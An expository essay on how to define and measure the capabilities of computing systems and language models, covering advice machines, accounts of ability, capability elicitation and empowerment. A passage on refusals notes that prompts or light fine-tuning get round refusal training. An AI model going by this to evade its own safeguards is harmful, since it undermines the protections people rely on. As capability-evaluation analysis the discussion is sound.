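Wiedermann and van Leeuwen show that communities of transducers have the same computational power as interactive Turing machines whose advice strings grow at most linearly in length. They define a community as a changing but always finite set of transducers that use parts of a shared environment as memory and send one another messages. Members can appear, disappear or receive new programs at any time. A machine can simulate a community because, at each moment, a finite description lists the members, their programs and the messages in transit, and advice can supply whatever the machine can't compute about how these change. Conversely, a community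 can simulate a machine because someone who updates a member's program can include the next advice string in the update.

The updates have to continue forever, because a designer could build any finite number of them into the machine from the start, as Wiedermann and van Leeuwen acknowledge. They describe the development of human society and the Internet as unpredictable and conclude that no Turing machine without advice could simulate it. But a short program with a hidden starting value can produce a random-looking sequence that an observer can't predict, and that sequence is still computable. Truly random updates would almost certainly form an uncomputable sequence, but they wouldn't let the machine decide whether programs halt. The theorem applies to every sequence of updates that the model allows, so it doesn't establish whether the actual sequence is uncomputable.

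Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call the power of lineages and communities "super-Turing", but deny that these systems can solve the halting problem in practice. Advice that would solve it exists as a mathematical function, and so does a lineage containing the same information. However, no algorithm can produce either, and there is no reason to expect an environment to supply the right inputs by itself. The thesis *The emergent hypercomputational power of artificial living systems* examines their claim and notes that hypercomputation, artificial life and emergence all lack generally accepted definitions.

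### A table of every answer

If advice can be of any length, a single program can realise every causal behaviour on streams of 0s and 1s by looking up each reaction in a table. For a given behaviour, let f(n) list the correct nth reactions to all 2ⁿ possible input strings of length n, in numerical order of the inputs. For the parity machine, f(1) is 01, f(2) is 0110 and f(3) is 01101001. The program stores its inputs, requests f(n) after the nth symbol, finds the entry for the string it has received and outputs it. Each table is finite and depends only on n, so it is legitimate advice.

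The only drawback is delay. At step 20 the table already has 1,048,576 entries, and finding the right one takes time. During the search, the machine stores new symbols and outputs λ. Every search ends, so the machine satisfies the finite-delay condition, and its 0s and 1s are correct and in the right order.

A lineage can avoid the delay if member n has a global state for every input string of up to n symbols. Each new symbol takes the active member into the state for the string received so far, and the transition carries the correct output. Control then passes to the next member. A machine with advice can't generally match this timing, because in n steps it can reach only about n squares of any advice string, while the table for step n has 2ⁿ entries. Lineages and machines with advice therefore realise the same behaviours only if delay is ignored.

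Apart from delay, the top class contains every causal behaviour. If all we know about a kind of system is that it belongs to this class, we can rule out only behaviours that would require future inputs.

*Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, a later defence of Wegner's position by Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin, uses a similar construction. They take an arbitrary set of words and build an endless chain of finite automata, one for each word. Each automaton accepts its own word and passes any other word to the next automaton. The chain accepts exactly the words in the set, even if no Turing machine could. The list of automata is the list of accepted words, so the chain already encodes which words to accept, though Wegner and colleagues stress that each automaton is simple and has no access to uncomputable information. They concede that their proof shows only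 that the chain exists, not how to construct it. The chain also never rejects a word outside the set, because the automata keep passing it along forever.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann anticipate part of this problem in *The Turing Machine Paradigm in Contemporary Computing*, a paper on networked computers. They forbid advice that depends on the input, because such advice could contain a ready-made answer to the problem the machine is working on. They also limit the length of the advice at time t to a polynomial in t, such as t³, because very long strings could contain answers to all present and future problems. They describe both restrictions as somewhat arbitrary.

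Limiting the length of the advice doesn't stop the machine from getting the tables if it may take as long as it likes to react. Even with one bit of advice per step, the machine could store its inputs and wait until it had received the table it needed. The tables for the first 20 steps take 2,097,150 bits in total, so the 20th reaction would come after about two million steps, which is still a finite delay. To exclude behaviours, we have to limit the machine's memory or the time it takes to react.

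### The coral colony and human society

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen apply their ranking to a coral colony, which they describe as a stationary but growing arrangement of simple organisms. They conclude, admittedly with some exaggeration, that it has in principle the same computational potential as a developing human society. Both belong to the top class because they can grow without limit, go on forever, and change in ways that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen take to be uncomputable.

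This equality holds between kinds of system. For every causal behaviour, some imaginable sequence of growing colonies would realise it, if organisms of exactly the right design appeared in exactly the right places. An actual reef grows in one way, and the theorem doesn't imply that it could do anything a society does. The two kinds rank as equal because the ranking includes arrangements that nobody could find, regardless of how large they would have to be.

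Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say the difference lies in efficiency. They calculate that a coral colony would have to grow exponentially to keep pace with a society that develops at a polynomial rate.

### Limits on size

Efficiency can be compared by limiting the size of each member of a lineage. Under a polynomial limit, member i may have size at most p(i), where p is a polynomial such as p(i) = i³. Size is the number of states in a finite transducer, or the number of simple connected units in a neural net.

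A transducer with m states can store much less information than a net with m units. The transducer is always in just one of its states, so it can store only log₂ m bits. Each unit of the net is either on or off, so the net has 2ᵐ possible configurations and can store m bits. A transducer may therefore need more than a million states to store what a net can store in 20 units.

| Members of the lineage | Limit on size | Memory of the matching Turing machine | Length of its advice |
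|---|---|---|---|
| Finite transducers | Polynomial | Logarithmic | Polynomial |
| Neural nets | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Finite transducers | Exponential | Polynomial | Exponential |

The table gives the equivalences that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen state. The match for neural nets is slightly looser because the nets read several inputs at once. Memory here means working space as a function of the number of symbols received, excluding the advice string.

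A single behaviour separates the two polynomial classes. Suppose a machine outputs 0 at odd steps. At each even step 2s, it outputs 1 if the current symbol matches the symbol at step s, and 0 otherwise. After 40 symbols, it still needs symbols 21 to 40, because it will compare them with the symbols at even steps 42 to 80. It must therefore distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible strings.

Suppose member i of a lineage of transducers has i³ states. Each handover requires an input symbol, so only the first 41 members can become active within 40 symbols. Together they have 741,321 states, which is too few. A larger polynomial postpones the failure but can't prevent it, since the number of strings doubles with every two extra symbols. Extra time doesn't help either, because the transducer can't recover symbols it hasn't stored. A neural net can store the 20 symbols in 20 units and use some more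 to track the positions.

Lineages of polynomial-size neural nets can still realise every causal behaviour if delay doesn't count, because they have room to store their inputs until a later member has a large enough table. If every reaction has to come on time, they realise very few, because the descriptions of the first n members contain only polynomially many bits, whereas a behaviour over n steps involves 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 separate choices.

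The exponential growth that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen require of the coral also depends on how we measure the colony's size. It applies if size is the number of distinguishable states. If size is instead the number of organisms, and each can be in two states and influence its neighbours, then a colony of m organisms has 2ᵐ configurations and resembles a neural net more than a transducer with m states.

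### Language models

More than twenty years later, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2024) apply the same ranking to large language models in *Large Language Models and the Extended Church-Turing Thesis*. Their extended thesis is that interactive Turing machines with advice can model all effective information processing. They present their results as confirmation that the thesis also covers language models. But machines with advice can realise any causal behaviour apart from its timing, so it is hard to see what causal system could have refuted the thesis.

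They first consider a fixed model, which no longer learns and whose weights have finite precision. They treat it as deterministic and give it no external memory. Such a model has finitely many internal configurations, so a finite-state transducer can simulate it, though the transducer would have an extremely large number of states.

For the converse, Wiedermann and van Leeuwen take any transducer and any length n and describe a language model that reproduces the transducer's outputs on all inputs of up to n symbols. The transducer's transition rules are the words of an artificial language, and at each step the model predicts the one rule that applies to the current state and symbol. They conclude that fixed models and deterministic finite-state transducers have equal power within the models' input limits. A longer input may require a different model, whereas a single transducer can continue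 forever.

They use a similar method to simulate a Turing machine that needs at most k squares of working tape. Every possible configuration of the tape becomes a word, and the next word is the configuration that follows. The number of possible configurations grows exponentially with k, and so does the size of the model.

A lineage of language models can continue the simulation with no limit on k. Whenever the tape no longer fits or the advice changes, a new model takes over with the information its predecessor had built up. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate the lineage if its advice contains a full description of each successive model. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that lineages of language models match interactive Turing machines with advice. They again add that this doesn't mean such lineages can solve undecidable problems.

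Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call their paper "pre-formal" and only outline most of the proofs. They assert that tuning a model's attention mechanism, which relates each word to earlier ones, would eventually make the simulation completely accurate, but they don't prove that training would achieve this. Their argument about lineages uses very little that is specific to language models, because any sufficiently large finite-state machines could take their place. They also infer that generating knowledge is not, in general, an algorithmic process. That would follow for actual language models only if no program could generate the sequence of their successive versions, which the theorem doesn't establish.

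The paper also says that language models are limited in simple arithmetic, logical tasks and planning when their training data contain too few examples. This is out of date, and such limits never followed from having a finite number of states. A transducer with two states can add binary numbers of any length if it receives their digits in pairs from the right, because it only has to store whether to carry a 1. Other operations require more memory as the numbers grow, but for any fixed length a large enough finite-state machine can perform them correctly.

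Wiedermann and van Leeuwen contrast their approach with a 2023 result by Dale Schuurmans, who gave a language model an external memory that it could read and write. With suitable prompts and no change to its weights, the model and its memory could simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine's program. The construction works like the transducer that marks its environment, with the model as the finite control and the external memory as the tape. The model alone is still a finite-state machine, but if the system's boundary includes the memory, the system reaches the level of Turing machines without a sequence of successors or uncomputable advice.

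## What a system can do and what it does

A language model with fixed weights and no randomness has a single behaviour, as the parity machine does. People still say it can translate, add and write code, even when it is doing none of these. The single behaviour covers part of what they mean, because it includes how the model responds when asked to translate. It doesn't include what the model would do with other settings, with a calculator or after further training. To make "can" precise, an evaluator has to state which of these variations she allows.

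### Repertoires and permitted set-ups

She can vary the inputs, the goal she gives the system, or the system itself.

Opening inputs can change how a machine responds to everything that follows. After a single 1, the parity machine responds to the rest of the stream as the machine with exchanged outputs would, and another 1 changes it back. The evaluator can therefore get two behaviours from it by choosing the opening inputs. She can get one from the echo machine and six from the three-step machine. The number of available behaviours always equals the number of states in the smallest transducer that realises the machine's behaviour. A programmable computer offers many more behaviours, because the opening input can be a program.

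Some systems also accept a goal. A thermostat has a dial for the target temperature, and a chess program might accept an instruction to lose. Varying a goal that the system receives as an input is one way of varying its inputs. If the evaluator instead changes her standard of success without telling the system, the score changes but the system's behaviour does not. For example, on strings of three symbols, the same parity machine scores 8 out of 8 when judged on parity and 4 out of 8 when judged on repeating the last symbol.

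Changes to the system itself range from flipping a switch to replacing the whole program.

A *set-up* is one combination of opening inputs, goal, settings, tools and internal changes. If P is the set of permitted set-ups, the *repertoire* R(S, P) is the set of behaviours that the system S shows under at least one set-up in P. A deterministic system with one permitted set-up has only one behaviour in its repertoire. If P lets the evaluator write any transition table into a two-state machine, the repertoire is the whole class of two-state behaviours, so B(K) is a special case of a repertoire. Enlarging P can add behaviours but never removes any. A larger repertoire isn't necessarily more useful, since one of the three-step machine's six behaviours is to output 0 forever.

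*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction for machine-learning models. A capability is latent if prompting or steering the model can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. The paper counts a capability as present if the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline, even when the wording changes slightly. If one prompt in 100 leads to 95% correct answers and the other 99 lead to none, the average is below 1%, even though the repertoire contains a behaviour that answers nearly every question.

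The repertoire closely resembles the modal analysis of ability in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out. Under this analysis, a person can do something if she does it in some possible situation that meets a stated condition. Anthony Kenny objected that a hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime without having the ability to hit it. He also pointed out that he could pick a card that was either red or black on request, but could not do the same for a red card or for a black one. Both objections are weaker if the person has to succeed reliably. Every way of drawing from a face-down pack produces a red or black card every time, but none produces a red card much more than half the time.

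### Would it succeed if it tried?

An older account of ability, the *conditional account*, considers only one situation instead of a range. On this account, a person can do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) traces the idea from David Hume to G. E. Moore, whose 1912 version used "chose" instead of "tried". Later philosophers preferred "tried" because people do many things without first choosing to.

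Keith Lehrer published the best-known counterexample in 1968. A man has a pathological aversion to red sweets and can't bring himself to reach for one. If he did try to take one, he would succeed, so the conditional account wrongly implies that he can. The account can also wrongly imply that someone lacks an ability, as when a good golfer tries to make an easy putt and misses. In the seminar notes *Week 3*, Mandelkern (2024) adds a man who breathes normally except when he tries to, and a lift that can carry 1,500 pounds although lifts don't try to do anything.

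Defenders can answer the golf example, but not the example of the man with the sweets, by separating general from specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racket. She has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability, which requires being in a position to serve now. The golfer may likewise have had the general ability but lacked the specific one on that occasion.

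Mandelkern and two co-authors proposed a repair in 2017, on which a person can do something if some action is practically available to her and she would do the thing if she tried that action. The golfer could have succeeded by aiming slightly further left. The man who can't breathe normally by trying to could do so by playing the piano. No available action would lead Lehrer's man to take a sweet. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the account doesn't explain what makes an action practically available, and Kittle argues that Lehrer's objection still applies.

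Whether an agent can do something may depend on how its possible actions are listed. In one of Mandelkern's examples, Lucie faces 100 buttons. Number 77 disarms a bomb and the others detonate it, but she doesn't know which is which. She can disarm the bomb if the list includes "push button 77", but almost certainly can't if it contains only "disarm the bomb" and "don't". The first list supplies the information needed to pick one button from 100, which is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. An evaluator who tries 100 prompts and reports the one that worked has supplied similar help, so a list of permitted set-ups can include part of the answer.

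### Harding and Sharadin on machine-learning models

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts the conditional account to language models. It takes the model to be only the core function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each possible next token. Everything else, including the prompt and the procedure for choosing a token from the scores, is part of the background conditions, which serve as set-ups.

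Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners assume that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some background conditions. They object that success can be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34, the right answer is no evidence that the model can add. They therefore require that, under some background conditions, the model reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They describe such a model as "trying" to do the task, without implying that it has a will.

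One behavioural test for whether a system is trying compares its outputs across small changes to the input. If the input is "What is 23 + 34?", changing 23 to 24 should change the output, but rewording the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. The evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and counts successes among the rest.

We can run this test on the small machines, with parity as the task. Flipping one of the symbols received so far changes the correct answer, but rearranging them doesn't. The zero machine's output never changes, so it never counts as trying, and the evaluator discards the half of its answers that happen to be right. Once the echo machine has received more than one symbol, flipping an earlier one doesn't change its output, so the evaluator also discards its correct answers from that point on. The machine with exchanged outputs passes both parts of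 the test and counts as trying at every step, though it is always wrong unless the background conditions include relabelling its outputs.

The three-step machine exposes a weakness in counting only attempts. It tries on strings of up to three symbols and gets them all right. From the fourth symbol on, its constant 0s don't count as trying, so the evaluator discards its failures. Of the 2,046 strings with between one and ten symbols, it tries on 14 and gets all 14 right. A system can therefore succeed at every attempt and still be unable to do nearly all of the task. Harding and Sharadin do warn against claims about domains where a model tries on only a narrow range of queries. That warning is essential to the method, because without it an inability that shows up as output that ignores the input would never count against a system.

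They acknowledge other limits. The test can't distinguish capabilities that always lead to the same outputs, and for a task such as translation almost any change to the input is relevant. They suggest that evaluators may sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings.

The account also affects how evaluators should compare models. A prompt may suit one model and hamper another, so using the same prompt for every model can be unfair. Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions most favourable to it. To exclude prompts that contain the answer, they would rely on the test for whether a model is trying.

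### A system that can answer but declines

Suppose a parity machine has a lock. While locked, it outputs a dash whatever it receives, and a switch on its case unlocks it. A second machine cannot track parity and always outputs a dash. While the first machine is locked, the two realise the same behaviour, so no sequence of inputs distinguishes them. If the permitted set-ups include flipping the switch, the first machine's repertoire includes parity and the second's does not. Otherwise, their repertoires are identical.

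If the key were an input, such as the sequence 1, 0, 1, the machine's behaviour would already include correct parity reports on every stream that begins with that sequence. An evaluator might miss the sequence, but she wouldn't need to alter the machine to find it.

Language models that refuse requests resemble the machine with an input key, at least when some prompt gets round the refusal. Developers often train models to refuse by fine-tuning them on human preferences. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training mostly leaves the capability intact and makes the model try less often. They point out that it changes the model little compared with earlier training, that further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and that suitable prompts get round it.

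Scoring models only on the questions they attempt can reverse their ranking. Say one model declines 80 of 100 questions and answers 19 of the other 20 correctly, while a second attempts all 100 and gets 60 right. The first scores 19% on all the questions but 95% on those it attempted, and the second scores 60% either way. The first may have attempted only the easy questions, though. If it had also answered the other 80, its score could have been anything from 19% to 99%. The refusals are missing data, and discarding them is safe only if the model would have done about as well on those questions as on the ones it attempted.

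Lehrer's objection applies again if the training works perfectly and no prompt ever makes the model try. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that the training has removed the ability. Harding and Sharadin accept that this is a problem for their account and reply that they could also require the action to be practically available, as measured by the probability that the model produces a string that counts as performing it. A perfectly trained model would then lack the capability. They are also unsure whether the claim that the model would succeed if it tried has a definite truth value.

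Whether the system has the capability depends on the repertoire. The capability is absent if only prompts can vary, but it may be present if someone can also adjust the weights. A company that keeps the weights secret can focus mainly on prompts, whereas one that publishes them has to consider what others could do by retraining the model.

### Discounting large modifications

Harding and Sharadin regard a fine-tuned model as a new model. They add that if a little fine-tuning brings out a capability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it, and that the computation required might measure how hard the capability is to elicit. One can build a full measure on this principle by scoring a system under every permitted modification and giving less credit for success that needs a larger modification.

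Let f(g, s) be the best score, from 0 to 1, that the system achieves on goal g with a modification of size s or less. The goal belongs to the evaluator, and the system receives it only if a modification conveys it. Since a larger allowance can't lower the best score, f never falls as s grows. A function w(s) discounts large modifications, and v(g) is the importance of the goal. The *modification-weighted capability* of the system is then

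C = Σ v(g) ∫ w(s) f(g, s) ds,

where the sum runs over goals and the integral over all sizes from zero upwards. A weather vane gets nearly full marks for pointing into the wind, but someone would have to rebuild it for almost any other goal, so its total is low. A system that needs only a short instruction for each new goal gets a high total.

Two goals, parity and echo, are equally important, and each is scored on the last output for every string of three symbols. The evaluator needs 8 bits to replace a two-state machine's transition table, two for each of its four entries. A third machine outputs only 0s at first but has a dial that can be set to parity or echo with 2 bits. The discount halves the credit either with every extra bit or with every 8 extra bits.

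| Machine | Credit halves with every bit | Credit halves with every 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Parity machine, replaceable table | 0.751 | 0.875 |
| Zero machine, replaceable table | 0.502 | 0.750 |
| Machine with a dial | 0.625 | 0.920 |

For instance, the machine with a dial scores 0.5 on each goal before any change and 1 after 2 bits. Under the steeper discount, the 0.5 gained after 2 bits counts for a quarter of its value, so the total is 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625. The parity machine scores 1 on parity immediately but needs 8 bits to reach a full score on echo. It scores higher than the machine with a dial under the steeper discount and lower under the gentler one, and nothing about the machines determines which discount is right.

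The size of a modification is no easier to define. A change to a model's weights is enormous if written as a list of new numbers, but may be small if written as an instruction to train on 50 examples. Algorithmic complexity doesn't solve the problem, because it depends slightly on the programming language. That hardly matters for long strings, but here the shortest modifications get most of the credit, and if credit halves with every bit, a language that adds 10 bits divides the credit by 1,024.

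Considering every goal and every modification is impossible in practice. A workable version only allows designers to modify a system by writing text into a file that it can read before it starts. The length of the file is the size of the modification. Designers build their systems knowing the environments but not the goals, and then write a separate file for each goal. This measures how well a system turns information into performance. The file can still contain the answers, and 8 bits would be enough to list them all for the eight strings above. The discount penalizes this heavily only when there are many answers.

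### When reprogramming is free

If we allow every modification and apply no discount, programs no longer differ in capability. A general-purpose computer can then produce any computable behaviour whose program and working data fit in its memory. A laptop with a chess program has the same repertoire as the same laptop with a blank disk. A trained language model has the same repertoire as a file of random numbers of the same size on the same machine, because someone could overwrite either. Computers then differ only in their memory, speed and connections to the outside world.

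This extreme describes hardware, and the opposite extreme, which allows no modification, describes a single behaviour. Most claims about capability fall between them. A related distinction is between a system's potential capability, which is every state it could reach by some valid combination of its actions, and its actual capability, which is every state it can reach with the knowledge and resources it has. Someone in front of a lock with 1,000 combinations can potentially open it at once, because one of the combinations she could dial is correct. If she doesn't know which one and each attempt takes five seconds, trying them all takes about 83 minutes. In ten minutes she can try 120, which gives her a 12% chance of opening the lock.

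### Where the system ends

A repertoire also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Suppose an agent loses its legs but its brain is unaffected. If the system is the whole body, its competence has fallen, because it can achieve far fewer goals. If the system is the brain alone, with nerve signals as inputs and outputs, its behaviour is the same map from inputs to outputs as before. It would still respond to signals from legs as it used to, but those signals no longer arrive. It is therefore useful to reserve "intelligence" for something in the brain's processing and "competence" for what the agent achieves with its body and surroundings.

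A woman who can't memorise a 100-digit number can still repeat it next week if she writes it down in a notebook. We can count the notebook as part of the system, like the marks that the transducer left in its environment. We can also draw the system's boundary at her skin and list the notebook among the permitted set-ups, in which case reading it is an input. Either way, she can repeat the number with a notebook, but the claim that she "can do it" is ambiguous unless we specify whether the notebook is allowed.

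Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that the disposition to perform tasks belongs to an agent in a context, never to the agent alone. They compare this to a battery, a wire and a bulb socket, which can light a bulb only when all three are combined. They conclude that the intelligence of different agents is incommensurable. This seems too strong, because an engineer can compare two batteries by putting each in the same circuit, even though neither can light a bulb alone. Agents are harder to compare because the context that suits one may not suit another, which is a reason to report results for several contexts.

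Harding and Sharadin draw the model's boundary to include whatever stays fixed across all evaluations. They apply their account to an imaginary content filter that blocks every harmful output. The model and filter together can't produce such outputs, but the model keeps the general ability to produce them, much as a vase in bubble wrap is still breakable.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader claim about agency, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They argue that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame with four parts:

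- a boundary around the system;
- a choice of causal variables, which determines whether the system is the source of its actions;
- a principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones;
- a decision about which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

Abel and colleagues give a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as an example of a trivial goal, since an observer could describe it as wanting 20 degrees. For the boundary, they cite Niels Bohr's example of a stick that may or may not count as part of the person holding it, depending on what she is doing with it. They argue philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work.

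Defining capability as behaviour requires much less of this frame. Once the boundary and the signals that cross it are fixed, the system's behaviour is a matter of fact, whether or not anyone regards the system as having goals. Defining its repertoire requires only one more choice, the list of permitted set-ups. These choices are conventional, but if two evaluators make the same choices and disagree about the result, at least one of them is wrong.

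Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to fixing the boundary at all. They argue that definitions of intelligence that start with a separate agent and environment leave out how agents form and become distinct from their surroundings. A growing colony or a company that absorbs others has no single boundary. An evaluator can let the boundary change over time, as the definition of a lineage does when one machine hands over to the next. This records what the changing system does, but it still doesn't explain how the boundary formed.

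### What a person can do with the system

*Effectiveness* measures what a system and its user can do together. For example, Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that couldn't create it by itself. System X is at least as effective as system Y if a person with X can do everything the same person could do with Y, in the same time or less. X is strictly more effective if the person can also do at least one thing faster.

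This again leaves many pairs unranked. If a translation takes 10 minutes with X and 15 with Y, but the accounts take five minutes with X and four with Y, neither system is at least as effective as the other. The result also depends on the user. The parity machine with an input key is useful only to someone who knows or finds the sequence 1, 0, 1.

Effectiveness depends on control as well as skill. A system that pursued one fixed goal very well, whatever its user wanted, would be of little use for anything else. It could still be dangerous, so low effectiveness does not guarantee safety.

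The comparison also requires a decision about what the person may use instead. In 2012, someone with the image classifier AlexNet could sort more pictures than she could without it. Today she could download a better classifier for free, so AlexNet gives her no advantage unless the comparison excludes later tools. Attaching a date to the comparison solves this problem for software. It works less well for knowledge, because once everyone has learned of a system's discovery, nobody can go back to working without it.

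## Measures that need no goal: empowerment, plasticity and interactivity

Comparing systems by repertoire or effectiveness leaves many of them unranked. Modification-weighted capability gives every system a number, but only after someone chooses the goals and how important each one is. Information theory and algorithmic complexity provide numerical measures that need no goals. They capture how strongly a system's actions affect what it later observes, how strongly its observations affect its actions, or how much its past and future have in common.

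### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, looked for a general quantity that could guide an animal or a robot with no particular task. They noticed that several specific advantages all give their holder more options. Sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach new places, money lets a person do more things, and players of the board game Othello do better when they keep more moves available. They generalised these advantages as empowerment, which is the most information that a system's actions can carry to its later observations.

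Information here means a reduction in uncertainty. If a quantity Y has 2ᵏ equally likely values, its uncertainty H(Y) is k bits, so a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the average amount by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about Y. To calculate n-step empowerment, we treat a sequence of n actions as a message and the observation that follows as what the receiver gets:

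E = max I(A₁ … Aₙ; Sₙ),

where S is the state of the system's sensor and the maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. Communication engineers call this maximum the capacity of the channel. A lever that reliably switches a visible lamp on or off gives its user 1 bit of empowerment. If the lamp ends up in the wrong state one time in ten, the figure falls to 0.53 bits.

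Empowerment uses the maximum because mutual information depends on how often the system takes each action. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of a system with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the system takes each action equally often, the mutual information is less than 0.1 bits, because the outcome is nearly always the same. If it takes the one action with a different effect half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, which correctly reflects two distinct options.

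Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment – an Introduction* that when every action has only one possible outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable observations the system can bring about. Suppose a robot on a square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. In three steps it has 5³ = 125 possible action sequences, but on open ground they lead to only 25 different cells. Walls reduce the number of reachable cells further.

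| Starting position | Cells within 1 step | Within 2 steps | Within 3 steps | Three-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 5 | 13 | 25 | 4.64 bits |
| Beside a long wall | 4 | 9 | 16 | 4.00 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 6 | 10 | 3.32 bits |

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) describes a robot that shares a grid with a box. In five steps on open ground the robot can reach 61 cells, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. A fixed box blocks some paths and lowers the figure to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the robot can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the robot can then produce about 221 combinations of its own position and the box's. The gain disappears if the sensor reports only the robot's position, even though the robot still pushes the box as before. Empowerment therefore counts only the effects that the system can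 sense. A robot that sensed only the colour of its cell on a chequered floor would have 1 bit of empowerment anywhere on the grid.

Empowerment also depends on the number of steps. In a 100-cell maze used by Klyubin and colleagues, a robot in the best position can reach 85 cells in ten steps, and cells with high empowerment tend to have a short average distance to all the others. However long the robot moves, its empowerment can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, because the sensor has only 100 possible readings at the end. This limit no longer applies if the whole sequence of observations counts as the message received. For example, someone who chooses whether a lamp is on or off at each of T steps has 1 bit of empowerment over its final state and T bits over its history.

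These calculations fix the action sequence in advance. A system that can react to what it observes sometimes has more empowerment. Suppose a system sees the result of a coin toss and then sets a switch to 0 or 1, and a lamp lights if the switch differs from the toss. If the setting is chosen before the toss, the lamp has a one-half chance of lighting either way, so the choice has no influence on it. A system that sees the toss first can choose whether the lamp lights, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. Recent definitions usually allow the system to react.

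### What the system could do, and with what result

Empowerment depends on a system's body and surroundings, not on the rule by which it chooses its actions. If the zero machine is connected to a lamp that lights whenever the machine outputs 1, and its input port reports whether the lamp is lit, its empowerment over the next observation is 1 bit, even though it never lights the lamp. The parity machine would have the same empowerment in its place. Klyubin and colleagues intend this, because they want to measure what an agent could do in principle. In the terms used for repertoires, the list of permitted set-ups contains every possible way of choosing actions.

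*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls this quantity potential empowerment and distinguishes it from effective empowerment, which measures the influence that a particular set of skills actually has. To calculate effective empowerment, one picks a skill at random and measures how much information the choice carries about the system's later state. A hiker on a mountain top has high potential empowerment because many trails start there, but her effective empowerment depends on whether she can walk down different trails on different occasions.

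Effective empowerment can distinguish between the small machines. Suppose the skills differ only in the opening input, which is 0 or 1, and every later input is 0. The parity machine's lamp then stays on after a 1 and off after a 0, so its effective empowerment is 1 bit. The echo machine's lamp is off from the second step onwards in both cases, so its effective empowerment is 0 bits. These values depend on which skills the evaluator allows, so the evaluator must again supply a list of permitted set-ups.

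Salge and colleagues hoped that empowerment would also indicate usefulness, because a system with many options should be well placed for whatever task comes next. Ji and colleagues prove a limited form of this for worlds with separate, countable states. They give each state a random reward, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and variance equal to the number of states. The system learns the rewards and then picks its best skill. Its expected reward is at least about half the information that its skills carry, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

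The guarantee is often weak. If 25 skills lead reliably to 25 different states, the theorem guarantees an expected reward of at least 1.6, while the true value is 9.8. The theorem also doesn't imply that a state with more empowerment has a higher expected reward. Suppose a system can reach either of two destinations with certainty from state A. From state B it can aim for any of three, reaching its target 80% of the time and each of the other two 10% of the time. Empowerment is 1 bit at A and 0.66 bits at B. But if the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the expected reward is 0.56 at A and 0.59 at B, because the benefit of a third option slightly outweighs the risk of missing the target.

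Ji and colleagues prove that in continuous worlds, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit of choosing among the skills stays arbitrarily small. For example, a robot arm that can move only within one millimetre might still be able to place its tip at any of a million positions that its sensor can tell apart. Its empowerment would be about 20 bits, but if the reward changes smoothly over metres, all million positions are worth practically the same.

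Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, identify two similar failures in machines meant to help people. Suppose one drinks machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee, while another always serves tea but lets the user choose among 1,024 patterns of lights. The user has 1 bit of empowerment with the first machine and 10 bits with the second, even though the second is useless to anyone who wants coffee. If the first machine's wires are swapped, so that pressing "tea" gives coffee, the choice of button still carries 1 bit, but nobody who trusts the labels gets the right drink. As with the parity machine whose outputs were exchanged, the difficulty is that an information measure captures whether different choices have different results, but not which result belongs to which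 choice. In simulations of random one-step environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment was correlated with measures that involve goals, but that both ranked the same state best only about half the time.

### Plasticity

A behaviour consists of reactions, so the influence of observations on actions is closer to this subject than empowerment is. Abel and colleagues call it *plasticity* in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*. Ordinary mutual information can't measure it, because I(X; Y) is symmetric and gives no hint of whether the actions influenced the observations or the reverse. Abel and colleagues start instead from directed information, which the engineer James Massey introduced in 1990:

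I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁ … Oᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁ … Aᵢ₋₁).

Each term is the information that the observations so far provide about the current action, beyond what the earlier actions provide. Abel and colleagues extend the formula to any two stretches of time, such as the influence of the first hundred observations on the next ten actions. A system's plasticity is the largest value the formula gives across a chosen set of environments.

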